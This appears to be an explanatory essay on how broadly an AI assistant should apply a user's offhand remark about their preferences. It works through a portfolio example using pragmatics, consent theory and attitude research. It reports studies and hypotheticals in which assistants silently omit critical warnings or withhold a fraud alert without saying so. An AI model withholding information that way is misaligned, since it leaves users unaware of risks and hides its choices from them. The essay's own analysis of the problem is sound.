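# How far an assistant should generalize a user's passing remark about their own preferences

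## What does a passing remark about one's own preferences leave open?

Users of AI chat assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude often state their preferences in brief remarks like "keep it short", "don't ask me about that" or "I don't want to know". Such a remark rarely specifies which topics or situations it covers, so the assistant has to decide how broadly to apply it. This decision matters more now that assistants can read their users' bank accounts and keep notes between conversations, which means a remark from March can affect an answer in October.

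Suppose a user who is getting help with a budget adds, "Don't tell me how my portfolio is doing, I don't want to know." Over the following weeks, the assistant sees that the portfolio has fallen in value again, that the broker has sent a form the user must sign by Friday, and that a fraud alert has arrived for the brokerage account. The user also asks whether they can afford a house.

The remark settles the first case, since another fall is exactly the news the user declined. The form is harder. It concerns the portfolio but not how the portfolio is doing, so the first half of the sentence doesn't rule out mentioning it. But the second half, "I don't want to know", has no object of its own, and a user who meant "keep all of this away from me" could have used the same words. A theft is certainly a fact about how the portfolio is doing, and the sentence makes no exception for it, though most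 people would want to hear of it anyway. The honest answer to the user's question about the house depends on a number they asked not to hear, and even a bare "not this year" reveals something about that number.

This can already happen in current products. OpenAI's *A new personal finance experience in ChatGPT* (2026) announced that some US subscribers could link their financial accounts, and illustrated the feature with a five-year home-buying plan. Free users in the US now have it too. ChatGPT can show daily changes in a user's stock holdings and upcoming payments, according to OpenAI's *Finances in ChatGPT*. The form and the fraud alert could reach ChatGPT through email, since OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* lists Gmail as a source it can draw on.

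### Terms

A preference is wanting one thing over another. Someone can prefer window seats without ever telling anybody. An instruction is a direction to do something, such as "book me a window seat". It may serve somebody else's wishes rather than the speaker's own, as in "use the long form, my boss likes it".

A passing remark is a statement a user makes about their own preferences while talking about something else, without stating it as a rule, as when someone checking train times adds "I hate sitting backwards". A standing preference is one the user intends to apply in future conversations until they change it, such as "from now on, always look for a forward-facing seat". A meta-preference is a preference about one's own preferences, knowledge or treatment, such as "don't ask me every time which seat I want".

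Assistants easily mistake an instruction for a standing preference. *MemBubble* (2026), a test of how stored notes affect a model's answers, includes a user who once says "rewrite this snippet in ANSI C", an older standard of C. A note that the user prefers C examples in ANSI C overstates this request, and the test's grading rules classify it as a one-off requirement presented as a lasting preference.

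The portfolio remark is phrased as an instruction but expresses a meta-preference, and the user made it in passing. The user never said whether it is also a standing preference.

Meta-preferences (preferences about how the assistant behaves) are harder to generalize than preferences about things. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, a 2026 account of ChatGPT's memory, gives both "I'm vegetarian" and "don't bring up Stan again" as preferences the assistant may need to follow in later chats. The first applies only to food, and to nearly all of it. The second could apply to anything the assistant writes, so it is unclear whether Stan may appear in a guest list the user asks for or in a summary of the user's email.

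### The dimensions of scope

Scope is the set of topics, times, people, levels of detail and circumstances to which a stated preference applies. Strength belongs on this list too, because a weak preference is more easily overridden than a firm one.

People who build assistants have had to treat these dimensions separately. *Jarvis* (2026), a design for a voice assistant, distinguishes preferences by duration. It applies "only sixty tonight" as a spending limit on a single order, but saves "keep forty as my usual limit". *HabitusMem* (Lu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a vegetarian preference that concerns only the user's partner and should not affect the user's own dinner. *MAESTRO* (2026), a system that adapts on-screen menus to what users tell it, records how strong each preference is and which stages of the task it applies to.

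Circumstances are the hardest to handle, because a preference can remain valid even when the situation calls for setting it aside. *PairPref* (2026) tests this with 1,227 pairs of cases. The two cases in each pair share the same preference and request and differ only in the situation, so the assistant should apply the preference in one but not the other.

A user's preference can depend on the setting. In *Why Bother Me Again?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) study what they call interaction preferences: how an assistant communicates, how much it explains, when it acts on its own and how it asks for missing information. They treat each preference as dependent on the user, the context, the attribute and the time. Their four simulated users, modelled on characters from two television comedies, wanted different treatment at work and in private life in 18 of 56 combinations of user and attribute.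 Fictional characters are weak evidence of how common this is, but the pattern is familiar. For example, someone may let an assistant send work emails unsupervised and still want to approve a message to their mother.

The portfolio remark allows at least two readings on every dimension.

| Dimension | Narrow reading | Wide reading |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | Gains and losses | Anything to do with the investments, including fees, forms and tax |
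| Duration | This conversation, or this bad month | Until the user takes it back |
| Level of detail | No figures, though "nothing needs your attention" is welcome | No hint of any kind |
| Whom it concerns | What the assistant tells this user | Also what it tells a spouse who shares the account |
| Cancelling circumstances | Lapses when the user could still prevent a loss, or asks a question that depends on the value | Holds through emergencies and through the user's own questions |
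| Strength | A mild wish to be spared | A firm refusal |

The user's words clearly favor one reading only on topic, where they point to gains and losses. With two readings on each of six rows, the thirteen-word sentence allows 64 combinations, and a sensible person could hold many of them. The later events also depend on different rows. The right response to the form depends on topic, and the right response to the fraud alert depends on what cancels the preference. The house question also depends on what cancels the preference, and then on level of detail, because the assistant might give a price range without giving the portfolio's value.

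### How an assistant retains the remark

Within one conversation, an assistant retains a remark because the text is still part of its input. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published rules for its models' behaviour, describes this input as a list of messages. Under these rules, a later message can supersede an earlier instruction, but if it is unclear whether the user has changed the subject, the model should lean towards treating the earlier context as still relevant. When a ChatGPT conversation grows too long for the model to process, the system shortens it, favouring the newest and most relevant material. The user may not know which parts remain.

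A passing remark carries over to later conversations only if the product keeps a record of it. Memory here means notes about a user that an assistant keeps and reads in later conversations. The model itself does not change; the software gives it the notes along with the user's new question. The first version of ChatGPT's memory, launched in April 2024, relied on strong cues such as "remember I'm traveling to Singapore in July". Since April 2025, a background process has also drawn notes from ordinary conversation. Claude adds to its notes as the user chats, and Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* stresses that users don't have to say "remember this".

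A passing remark can become a saved note without the user intending it, or it can go unsaved. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, Claude is designed to save nothing from a chat in which it has used linked financial accounts, so a remark made there about a portfolio should leave no note for the next conversation. ChatGPT, by contrast, can keep what users tell it about their money as "financial memories".

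Lu and colleagues observe that existing memory systems record what a user said but not where it applies, so an instruction for one occasion looks the same as a standing preference. Their own system writes each note with four fields: the claim, the evidence for it, its scope and its current status. If a note marks an oat-milk order as being for one delivery, the system doesn't apply it to the next. For the portfolio remark, though, the system would have to guess the scope. The note may also be firmer than the remark, a change known as status promotion.

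### The two errors

An assistant overgeneralizes when it applies a preference to cases the user did not mean it to cover, and undergeneralizes when it fails to apply the preference to cases they did.

An early study found that reducing a model's tendency to apply feedback too widely also tends to make it follow the feedback less where it does apply. *RLVF* (Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues, 2024) tested 100 pieces of feedback such as "Don't use emojis when drafting emails to my boss". Each was put in the prompt of a small model, which was told to apply it only where relevant. On a scale where 1 means following the feedback much better than before, the model scored 0.68 on requests the feedback covered, but its behaviour also shifted by 0.50 on requests it did not cover. Telling the model to reason first about whether the feedback applied reduced that shift to 0.25, but also lowered the first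 score to 0.40. A special training method achieved 0.56 and 0.15, better than the reasoning prompt on both measures. The model and the numbers are long out of date, but the differences between the methods suggest that the trade-off is real and can be reduced.

In the portfolio case, the assistant undergeneralizes if it opens on Monday with the news that the account is down four percent. The user cannot unhear it, and if they made the remark to keep themselves from selling in a panic, they may now sell. But they know at once what went wrong and can complain. *We Are Not Talking About AI Memory Enough* (Joshi, 2025) describes a milder version, which is irritating but also easy to notice. Joshi repeatedly told ChatGPT to ask its questions one at a time and found the preference among the saved memories in several wordings, but still could not rely on the assistant to follow it.

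When the assistant overgeneralizes, the user misses the Friday deadline, or a thief gets a few more days. On the house question, the assistant might leave out the losses without saying so, and the user might make an offer they cannot afford. These harms appear late, and the user has little chance of catching the error before then.

*Remembered as Brief* (Cahyono, 2026) tested whether a remembered preference for short answers leads models to omit important information, and whether their answers reveal the omission. Five inexpensive models answered 100 everyday questions, each paired with facts about the user that called for particular information, often a warning. Adding the line "Prefers short, simple answers" to the assistant's memory raised the share of answers missing a critical item from 16% to 64% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and from 4% to 14% for Claude Haiku 5.5. Depending on the model,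 78% to 96% of the answers missing a critical item gave no sign that anything had been left out. A short answer can still include the critical item. Asked where to put a generator, the same Gemini model fit the safe distance from the house into 23 words. AI models wrote and checked the questions, and Cahyono was the only human reviewer. When another model played the user and made plans from the answers, the brevity note did not produce clearly worse plans, so harm to actual readers is still a conjecture.

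If a user wants short answers, the assistant can add a line admitting that it left something out. There is much less room for this when the user doesn't want to know something, because "There is something about your portfolio I'm not telling you" is itself news, and probably bad news. If the assistant stays quiet instead, the user can't tell a week with nothing to report from a week with a withheld fraud alert. Complaints would normally correct a misreading, and Li and colleagues built their simulated users to reveal what they want only by reacting to what the assistant does, but users can't react to an omission they haven't noticed.

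### Infer, ask, or state the assumption

An assistant that hears the portfolio remark can infer how broadly it applies and act on that inference without comment. It can also ask a clarifying question before acting, or act on its best guess and tell the user what the guess is.

An assistant has to infer some of what a user wants, because no user will answer questions about every passing remark. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith), which describes the character Anthropic wants Claude to have, favours judgment over strict rules partly because a rule followed rigidly can stop serving its purpose. "Never mention the portfolio" becomes such a rule once the fraud alert arrives. But to judge when this has happened, the assistant needs some idea of the rule's purpose, and this user gave no reason.

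An assistant can ask about what it can't infer from a remark, though questions take some of the user's patience. OpenAI's *Model Spec* gives the example of an assistant that deletes all the files when a user says "clean up my desktop," and recommends that models notice which actions depend on assumptions about intent and ask where appropriate. Timing also matters when the user has said they don't want to know something. The assistant can safely ask "Would you want to hear about a really large loss?" on the day of the remark, but asking on the day of the loss would reveal it.

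The third response often goes together with the second. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by the blogger thezvi, lists "State assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate" among the Model Spec's guidelines. When the user makes the remark, the assistant might reply that it will leave out gains and losses but will still pass on anything the user has to sign and anything that looks like fraud. This reply takes one sentence, reveals nothing about the portfolio, and gives the user something to object to while objecting is still easy. It does not help with the house unless the assistant thought of that too.

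## How much of the scope do the words and the setting settle?

Listeners seldom take a sentence completely literally. When a host says "help yourself to anything", a guest understands that the offer covers the biscuits but not the car. Linguists' and philosophers' accounts of how people do this rule out some readings of the portfolio remark and make others more likely, but they can't settle how widely the remark applies if the user never decided that.

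### What the user left unsaid

Grice (1975), in *Logic and Conversation*, observes that conversation is usually cooperative. Listeners assume that a speaker is contributing what the conversation needs at that point, and Grice divides this assumption into maxims. Speakers should give as much information as the purpose requires and no more (Quantity), say only what they believe and have evidence for (Quality), be relevant (Relation), and be clear and brief (Manner). An implicature is something a speaker conveys without saying it. The listener works it out by asking what the speaker must think if they are following the maxims. When a driver says they are out of petrol and a passer-by answers that there is a garage round the corner, the driver gathers that the garage may be open, because otherwise the answer would be pointless.

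Relevance helps interpret the open-ended second half of the portfolio remark, "I don't want to know". It comes straight after "Don't tell me how my portfolio is doing" and most naturally explains that request, so a listener takes it to mean "I don't want to know how my portfolio is doing". Quantity supports the same reading. A user who wanted to hear nothing at all about their investments could have said "don't mention my investments", which is shorter. This user chose a longer, more specific phrase, so they probably meant something more specific that doesn't cover the form due on Friday.

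The user could have undone this inference by adding "and that goes for the paperwork too" without contradicting themselves. Grice called this cancelling an implicature, and it shows that the narrower reading is a reasonable guess about the user rather than part of what the words mean.

The guess also depends on what the user knew. Grice required that speaker and listener both have the relevant background facts, and that both know or assume this. Goodman and Frank, in *Pragmatic Language Interpretation as Probabilistic Inference*, describe an experiment on sentences like "some of the letters had checks inside". Listeners normally take this to mean that some letters had none, but their judgments changed with how many letters the speaker had opened. A user who doesn't realise that the assistant can see fraud alerts is like a speaker with unopened letters. They had no reason to think an exception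 for fraud was needed, so the assistant can infer very little from the omission.

### Limited domains and tolerated exceptions

A more sweeping remark, such as "Don't tell me anything about my portfolio," would have left much the same problem. Words such as "anything" and "every" are quantifiers, and listeners almost always apply them to a limited set of things, called the domain. In a 2000 paper reprinted in Stanley's *Language in Context* (2007), Stanley and Zoltán Gendler Szabó discuss the sentence "Every bottle is empty." Lisa has bought bottles for Max's home-made beer, and Max asks whether he needs to empty them first. When she replies "Every bottle is empty," he takes her to mean every bottle she just bought. In the budget conversation, "anything about my portfolio" would likewise mean anything of the kind the assistant might otherwise bring up, such as last week's return. It would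 hardly stop the assistant from naming the broker when the user asks for a list of their accounts.

Stanley and Szabó argue that the restriction is part of what the sentence expresses in its context, not just something the speaker hints at. If they are right, an assistant that names the broker hasn't disobeyed even the literal instruction. But they deliberately leave aside what makes one domain the right one in a given situation, which the assistant needs to know. It can know that "anything" means anything relevant here and still not know whether a fraud alert is relevant.

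Even within the right domain, a general statement may allow exceptions. If the user meant the remark to last, it resembles the sentences that linguists call generics ("ravens are black") and habituals ("Mary smokes after work"). An albino raven doesn't make "ravens are black" false. A listener also can't convert such sentences into a percentage. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Generic Generalizations* points out that people accept "ticks carry Lyme disease" although only about one tick in a hundred does, and reject "humans are right-handed" although more than ninety percent are.

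In one family of theories, generics describe what happens when things go normally. If so, the user has said what they want while the portfolio behaves normally, which includes bad weeks. A theft isn't normal, so they can want to hear about one without having misspoken. These theories don't easily explain why people accept "sharks attack swimmers", since a normal shark doesn't attack swimmers. Some generics also work as rules. Someone who says "boys don't cry" thinks a crying boy is breaking a rule, and a user who meant the remark as a rule could think a message about fraud breaks it too.

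*Exceptions to generics* finds that generics can hold despite irrelevant cases as well as exceptional ones. Of the later events, the theft is arguably an exceptional case, and the form may be an irrelevant one.

Tessler and Goodman (2016), in *The Language of Generalization*, give this vagueness a mathematical form. They treat a generalization as true when the share of cases it fits, *p*, is above some threshold, *θ*. Speakers never state the threshold, so the listener has to consider all the possible ones:

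L(p, θ | generalization) ∝ [1 if p > θ, otherwise 0] × P(θ) × P(p)

Let *p* be the share of occasions on which the user would rather not hear how the portfolio is doing, and suppose the user makes the remark when *p* is above some threshold *θ*. Suppose also that the assistant starts out thinking every value of *p* and *θ* equally likely. A high *p* is above more of the possible thresholds than a low one, so after the remark the assistant's belief in each value of *p* is proportional to that value. Its average estimate of *p* rises from one half to two thirds, but there is still a one in four chance that the preference holds on fewer than half of all occasions.

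Background knowledge affects how often someone must do something before a general statement about them is justified. A few climbs a year may be enough for "Mary climbs mountains", but three runs in a year would not justify "John runs". The model closely predicted which generalizations about categories, habits and causes people would endorse. However, the experiments didn't test how people act on a stranger's wishes about money, which is different from endorsing a sentence about John's running.

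### Venting, describing and instructing

The assistant also has to decide what the user was using the remark to do, and grammar is an unreliable guide. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* gives the example of "Could you close the door?", which has the form of a question but which people respond to by closing the door.

A user who reads an alarming headline and types "ugh, I don't even want to know what my portfolio is doing" is probably venting. They may want sympathy, and by the evening they may want the figure. A user who says "I never look at my investments" is describing a habit, which is some evidence of what they would like but isn't an instruction. The actual remark looks most like an instruction because "don't tell me" is an imperative, but people also use imperatives to vent, as in "don't talk to me about the trains".

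Exaggeration is a useful clue to scope. Goodman and Frank discuss a speaker who complains that an electric kettle cost $1,000. Because hardly any kettle costs that much, the listener concludes that the real price was lower and that the speaker is expressing annoyance at it. In their model, the listener infers the facts and the speaker's topic together. The same reasoning applies to a user who says after a market crash that they never want to hear about the portfolio again. "Never" is implausible as a plan for the next thirty years, so the assistant should give more weight to the feeling and less to the duration.

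People can express a wish without imposing a requirement. *Abstract Methods, Duties of Care, and the Scope of Consent* (Ichikawa, 2022) gives the example of a host who yawns at the end of a dinner party and remarks that it's getting late. Guests who stay are being rude, but they aren't trespassing. If the portfolio remark is more like the host's hint, an assistant that mentions the fraud alert has at worst been a little tactless. If it is an instruction that covers fraud, the assistant has overridden the user on a matter that was the user's to decide.

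### Weighing the readings

These clues point in different directions, and probability theory offers a way to combine them. Rational speech act models, which Goodman and Frank review, describe a listener who asks how likely a reasonably helpful speaker would be to choose these words for each thing they might mean. The listener then applies Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in light of evidence:

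P(meaning | words) ∝ P(words | meaning) × P(meaning)

The last term is the prior, which is how likely the listener thought each meaning was before hearing the words. The middle term is the chance that a speaker who intended that meaning would have used those words.

Goodman and Frank illustrate the model with three faces: one with a hat and glasses, one with only glasses, and one with neither. The speaker can say either "my friend has a hat" or "my friend has glasses", and says "glasses". Two faces fit, but a speaker whose friend wore the hat would often have mentioned it, because only one face has a hat. Suppose speakers choose each phrase in proportion to how likely a literal-minded listener is to pick the right face after hearing it. That listener always picks the hatted face after hearing "hat" and picks it half the time after hearing "glasses", so a speaker with the hatted friend says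 "glasses" one time in three. A speaker whose friend has only glasses says it every time. A listener who initially considered the faces equally likely ends up 75% sure that the friend is the one with only glasses.

For the portfolio, take two meanings. On the narrow one, the user minds only the daily rises and falls. On the broad one, they don't want any news of how the investments are doing, however large or lasting the loss. Say the assistant starts out 80% confident of the narrow meaning, because most people who make such remarks are tired of the daily noise. Say also that a user with the narrow meaning would choose these words with probability 0.2, and a user with the broad meaning with probability 0.3. Both figures are low because there are many ways to say either thing. The second is higher because the remark doesn't mention days, and somebody who minded only the daily changes would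 often have mentioned them. These numbers are invented, but the steps are the same for any others:

- narrow: 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16
- broad: 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06
- chance of the narrow meaning: 0.16 / (0.16 + 0.06) ≈ 0.73

The words count slightly against the narrow meaning, which is still more likely only because the assistant thought it four times as likely to begin with. Had the assistant started at 50%, the same words would have lowered the probability of the narrow meaning to 40%. Two assistants can therefore agree on how to weigh the words and still disagree about what this user meant, because they started with different probabilities.

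Further evidence changes the probability in the same way, and only the ratio of the two chances matters. Each row below starts from 0.73 and adds one more invented piece of evidence.

| What else the assistant notices | Which meaning makes it likelier | New chance of the narrow meaning |
|---|---|---|
| The user sounds strained | Broad, twice as likely | 0.57 |
| The user makes the same remark a week later | Broad, one and a half times as likely | 0.64 |
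| The user repeats it just after hearing of a 20% loss | Broad, ten times as likely | 0.21 |
| "I check it every morning and it ruins my day" | Narrow, three times as likely | 0.89 |
| "Whatever happens to it, I'm not selling before I retire" | Broad, four times as likely | 0.40 |

The figure for plain repetition is probably too high. It depends on the second remark being new evidence, but the user may just have a favourite phrase. The assistant can learn much more from a repeated remark when something has happened in between, because the user is then reacting to that event.

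A stated reason can help the assistant judge other cases as well as choose between two meanings. The user who won't sell before retirement has no use for market news, because it wouldn't change what they do. But they could act on a fraud alert by phoning the broker. Their reason therefore makes the broad meaning more likely for market losses and suggests an exception for theft.

The model's weak point is the assumption that speakers choose their words sensibly. Goodman and Frank say that listeners assume this, perhaps optimistically, and acknowledge evidence that real speakers are self-centred, make mistakes and talk under time pressure. All of this is likely in a passing remark. If the user would have typed the same thing whichever meaning they had, the two chances are equal, so the assistant learns nothing from the wording and is back at 0.8.

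The experimental support also comes mostly from small games. In one, participants divided $100 in bets among a few shapes that a speaker might have meant, and the model's predictions closely matched their average bets. A user talking about money has far more possible remarks and meanings to choose from than these games allow. A method called RP-Reasoner nonetheless applies pragmatic reasoning to how language models use remembered preferences.

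### Intention, communication or evidence

The calculation estimates what the user meant, and so assumes that their meaning fixes the scope of the remark. Philosophers of consent, who ask which acts a permission covers, dispute this assumption. The portfolio remark can be understood as an unusual permission. People would ordinarily expect an assistant with access to their accounts to mention a theft or a deadline, and the remark permits it to keep quiet about some things. The question is which things the permission covers.

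*The Scope of Consent* (Dougherty, 2021) concludes that the scope of a permission depends on evidence about how to interpret it. Woodard's *Review of Tom Dougherty, The Scope of Consent* sets out this view and the two that Dougherty rejects, using the example of an owner who lets a friend stay in a summer home when the friend would like to bring a dog.

On the intention view, the dog may come only if the owner intended to allow it. This protects the owner's autonomy, because controlling whether you give permission has little value if you don't also control what you permit. On the communication view, the owner must also get that intention across, so the friend must correctly understand that the dog is welcome. Its supporters reason that we don't really control what other people do unless they are acting on our permission.

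On Dougherty's evidence view, the dog may come if there is strong enough evidence that the owner meant the permission to cover it. This evidence includes what the friend can already draw on, such as customs about house guests and past dealings with the owner, and what the friend has a duty to find out, perhaps just by asking. How strong the evidence must be depends partly on the consequences of a misunderstanding.

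Dougherty's main objection to the other two views is that public meaning can override a private intention. In Woodard's version, the owner says "Please, bring your dog!" while picturing a golden retriever, but the friend's dog is a Labrador. The permission surely covers the Labrador, even if the owner privately intended to exclude Labradors. The user could be in the same position if they were thinking only of their shares when they typed "portfolio" and the account also holds bonds. In that case, an assistant that doesn't mention a dip in the bonds has done nothing wrong.

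If theft never crossed the user's mind, the answer on the intention view depends on how general their intention was. *The Permissive Intention Principle*, the chapter of Dougherty's book about this view, treats such intentions as dividing possible interactions into two sets. A user who intended "no news about its value, whatever the reason" has allowed silence about theft without picturing a theft, much as a host who says "bring your dog" allows a dog they have never met. A user who wanted to be spared the market's swings has not allowed that silence. If the intention was too vague to cover theft, the assistant has no permission to stay silent, because the view requires an intention to permit and the user had no such intention.

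On the communication view, the answer is the same for the hazy user, who had nothing to communicate. The view is stricter when a user meant to include theft but the assistant thought the user was talking about market swings. In that case, the assistant has no permission to stay silent.

On the evidence view, the assistant has to consider the words, the budget conversation, and what it knows about this user and about people generally. A court does something similar when it asks what a reasonable listener would have understood. A mistake about theft could seriously harm the user, so the assistant would need stronger evidence that they meant to include it than a thirteen-word remark in a conversation about a budget.

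For this user, then, all three views imply that the assistant should report the fraud. They differ more on small matters, such as a slight rise in a fund's yearly fee. If the user never thought about fees, the intention view lets the assistant stay silent only if the user's intention was general enough to cover them. The evidence view can allow silence on weaker grounds, because a mistake would matter little.

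Ichikawa objects that Dougherty has merged two questions: what a person permitted, and whether the other person took enough care to find out. Imagine someone asks to use your back yard while you are away, hoping to have a few friends over. You nod and say yes, but a passing train drowns out the words. The evidence is too weak under Dougherty's principle for the permission to cover the friends. Ichikawa thinks the permission does cover them, so someone who invites the friends without double-checking is careless with your rights but doesn't violate those rights.

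Dougherty's principle also has the odd consequence that a permission can expand without the speaker doing anything more, if the listener later finds more evidence about what the speaker meant. The principle can also require too much checking. Ichikawa describes a foreign-trained doctor whose patients might object to foreign degrees. The doctor would need evidence of each patient's attitude before operating. An assistant under the same duty would have to rule out many unlikely wishes before it could stay quiet about an ordinary bad week.

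Ichikawa's separation seems more useful for assistants. An assistant that withholds the fee notice with no idea whether the user would mind may turn out to be right, but its developers should still want to know that it was guessing, because the next guess may be about something more expensive than a fee.

### When the user never considered the case

Woodard complains that Dougherty's principle gives little practical guidance. A listener has to weigh conventions, shared history, the speaker's personality, the stakes and how much trouble it would be to ask, and then judge what is reasonable without a definition of "reasonable". Philosophers stipulate what everyone in their examples was thinking, so Woodard compares readers of those examples to examiners who have the answer key. The assistant has no answer key, and the user may not have a settled preference about cases they never considered.

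Grice allowed that what a speaker conveyed can be indeterminate, since several explanations may account equally well for why they said something, and the list of explanations may be open-ended. The calculation that produced 0.73 excludes this possibility because it divides all the probability between two meanings, as if the user must have had one of them in mind. If the user never thought about large losses, they meant nothing definite about them in March, so better evidence about what they meant won't settle the matter.

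The user's purpose in making the remark may still decide some cases. If they made it to keep themselves from selling in a panic, hearing about a theft doesn't defeat that purpose, and they would have made an exception for it at once if asked. The question about the house is harder. If someone had asked the user in March whether the assistant could use the portfolio's value to answer it, they might have said "of course" on a calm day and "just tell me yes or no" in the week after prices fell. If so, the remark never had a definite scope on this point, and the assistant has to predict what the user wants now.

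## How well does a general statement predict what someone will want in a particular case?

A general statement predicts someone's behavior over many occasions fairly well, but predicts it poorly on any one occasion unless the statement describes that occasion closely. The assistant can therefore infer from the portfolio remark that this user probably wants less news about their investments than most people do, but it can infer much less about what they want on the day the fraud alert arrives.

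### Statements and choices

A stated preference is what a person says they want, and a revealed preference is what their choices suggest they want. The portfolio remark is a stated preference. If the same user opens their broker's app every evening, those visits suggest a different preference. People also sometimes say they want a medical test and then don't take it.

The economic idea of revealed preference goes back to Paul Samuelson's work of 1938. Economists look at what people buy and what they can afford, then work out preferences that would explain the purchases. According to Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2008) in *How are Preferences Revealed?*, economists usually assume that these preferences also represent the person's true interests, but the assumption often fails. One of their examples is a worker who puts all their retirement savings into their employer's shares. In surveys,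 workers on average rate such shares as less risky than a diversified fund, so the choice may show a misunderstanding of risk rather than a taste for it.

### General attitudes and single acts

Psychologists had trouble finding the connection they had long assumed between attitudes and behaviour. *The Influence of Attitudes on Behavior* (Ajzen, Fishbein and colleagues, 2021) describes a 1969 review that found correlations between the two rarely above 0.30 and often near zero. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one quantity that the other accounts for, so at 0.30 attitudes account for only 9% of the variation in behaviour.

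Much of the weak link between attitudes and behaviour came from comparing a broad attitude, such as how favourably people viewed the church, with a single act, such as donating money. Someone equally fond of the church might give their time instead. Ajzen and Fishbein (1977), in *Attitude-Behavior Relations*, proposed describing both the attitude and the act by action, target, context and time. Reviewing earlier studies, they found strong relationships only where at least the target and the action matched. The need for this match became known as the compatibility principle.

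A specific attitude can predict behavior much better than a general one. Davidson and Jaccard (1979), in *Variables that moderate the attitude-behavior relation*, surveyed 244 married women in a Midwestern American city three times over two years, and compared their attitudes with whether they had a child or used the contraceptive pill. Women's general attitudes to contraception correlated at 0.08 with taking the pill, while a more specific measure of attitude correlated at 0.57. Predictions were considerably weaker over two years than over one, and weaker when a woman's views had changed during the first year. This gives an assistant a reason to trust a remark less as it ages, even if its wording fits the case exactly.

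The contrast appears in other subjects too. Ajzen and colleagues cite a 1995 meta-analysis of eight studies that varied how well the attitude matched the act and held everything else constant. Attitudes to the specific act correlated at 0.54 with behaviour, compared with 0.13 for general attitudes. Specific attitudes therefore accounted for 29% of the variation in behaviour, and general attitudes for less than 2%.

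These studies predicted what people would do, but the assistant has to predict what someone would like it to do, so the principle applies to the portfolio only by analogy. It is still a useful way to sort the later events.

| Later event | Same target as the remark? | Same action? |
|---|---|---|
| Another fall in value | Yes | Yes, the assistant would be volunteering news |
| Form to sign by Friday | No, it concerns paperwork | Partly, since the assistant would also be asking for a signature |
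| Fraud alert | Arguably, since a theft changes the value | Partly, since it is a warning the user can act on |
| House question | Yes | No, the user has asked |

Only another fall in value matches on both, so the remark is good evidence that the user wants silence in that case and weaker evidence in the others. The user didn't specify a context or time, so even the first row depends on the assistant's guess that the user's circumstances haven't changed.

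### Why the same remark predicts a pattern

General attitudes predict a person's behaviour much better when researchers add up many acts. In a 1974 study that Ajzen and colleagues describe, participants reported which of 100 religious behaviours they performed. Their attitudes to religion typically predicted any one behaviour poorly, but correlated at 0.61 to 0.71 with the total.

The reason is that each act also depends on things that have nothing to do with the attitude, such as a free evening or a lift to the service. These influences differ from act to act and largely cancel out in the total. If an attitude has the same correlation *r* with each of *n* equally variable acts, and any two of the acts have a correlation *c* with each other, then its correlation with the total is:

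r × √n / √(1 + (n − 1) × c)

Suppose the correlation between a general attitude and a single act (*r*) is 0.13, the figure in the meta-analysis, and the average correlation between acts (*c*) is 0.04. The attitude's correlation with the total of 100 acts is then 0.58. A general attitude can therefore be a good predictor of someone's behavior over many acts even when it predicts almost nothing about any one of them.

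An assistant that stops mentioning a user's portfolio may please that user on most days of the year and still be wrong to withhold a fraud alert. Developers who judge it by average satisfaction would probably miss the mistake, because one bad day hardly changes a yearly average.

A general attitude also predicts particular choices better when it is based on direct experience. In one experiment, some participants tried several types of puzzle while others only read descriptions and saw solved examples. Among those who had tried the puzzles, stated interest in each type correlated at 0.51 and 0.54 with two measures of which puzzles they chose in a free period. Among those who had only read about them, the correlations were 0.22 and 0.20. A user who turns down news after receiving daily updates throughout a market crash knows what those updates are like, but if they have never had a fraud alert,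 their remark about news in general is a poor guide to how they would feel about one.

### Imagined choices

The user made the remark without a particular choice in front of them. People's answers about an imagined choice often differ from what they choose when the consequences are real, which researchers call hypothetical bias. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026), which measures what AI models choose rather than what they say they would choose, cites List and Gallet (2001) as evidence that the two differ systematically in humans.

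At one company that Beshears and colleagues discuss, two thirds of survey respondents said they were saving too little for retirement. A third of those said they planned to raise their contributions within two months, but almost none did.

People can also behave better than their answers suggest. In the early 1930s, the sociologist Richard LaPiere travelled across the United States with a young Chinese couple, who received courteous service almost everywhere. He then wrote to the same hotels and restaurants asking whether they would accept Chinese guests, and nearly all who replied said no. Whoever answered the letter may not have served the couple, so this is weak evidence about individuals, but it suggests that refusing is easier in answer to a general question than face to face. A user who says they don't want news about their portfolio might likewise want to see a particular message from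 their broker.

Assistants can't correct for this gap by discounting every remark by the same amount. The savers overstated what they would do, while the hotels overstated what they would refuse, and an assistant can't tell from the remark alone which error it contains.

### Preferences that form when someone asks

A better question wouldn't always help, because the person may have no settled preference to uncover. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, cite the psychologist Paul Slovic for the view that people often construct a preference when asked for it. If so, the form of the question can help produce the answer.

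A well-known pair of gambles shows how this can happen, and *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) used several pairs like it. The first choice is between a sum *M* for certain and an 80% chance of a larger sum *H*. The second choice divides both chances by four, so it is between a 25% chance of *M* and a 20% chance of *H*. In standard economic theory, someone who takes the certain sum values *M* more than 0.8 times as much as *H*, so they should pick *M* in the second choice too. Many people switch to *H*.

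Three quarters of Ellis and Huang's participants reversed themselves at least once, in either direction, on problems of this general kind. Some reversals were probably slips, and some theories treat a liking for certainty as a stable preference. Either way, an assistant that used a person's first answer to predict their second would often have been wrong.

A user could easily say yes to both "Would you want to hear about a really large loss?" and "Should I keep quiet even if you lose half your savings?", though the two questions are about much the same event. An assistant that asked only one would record a clear preference and have no way to tell that the other wording would have produced the opposite one.

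### What choices add

If users' statements are this unreliable, an assistant might do better to rely on their past choices. Ellis and Huang tested this with 267 American adults. Each participant made 13 choices between pairs of lotteries and then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would choose for them. Real money was at stake. Claude Opus 4.5 then predicted 13 new choices, once from the person's earlier choices and once from the written instructions.

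The model predicted a person's choices correctly 74% of the time from their past choices, 71% from their written instructions, and 65% with no information about them. Two past choices from the more difficult problems were enough to match the accuracy of the instructions. The instructions did worse than past choices largely because of how people wrote them. When Claude wrote the instructions after seeing a participant's choices, accuracy rose to 73%.

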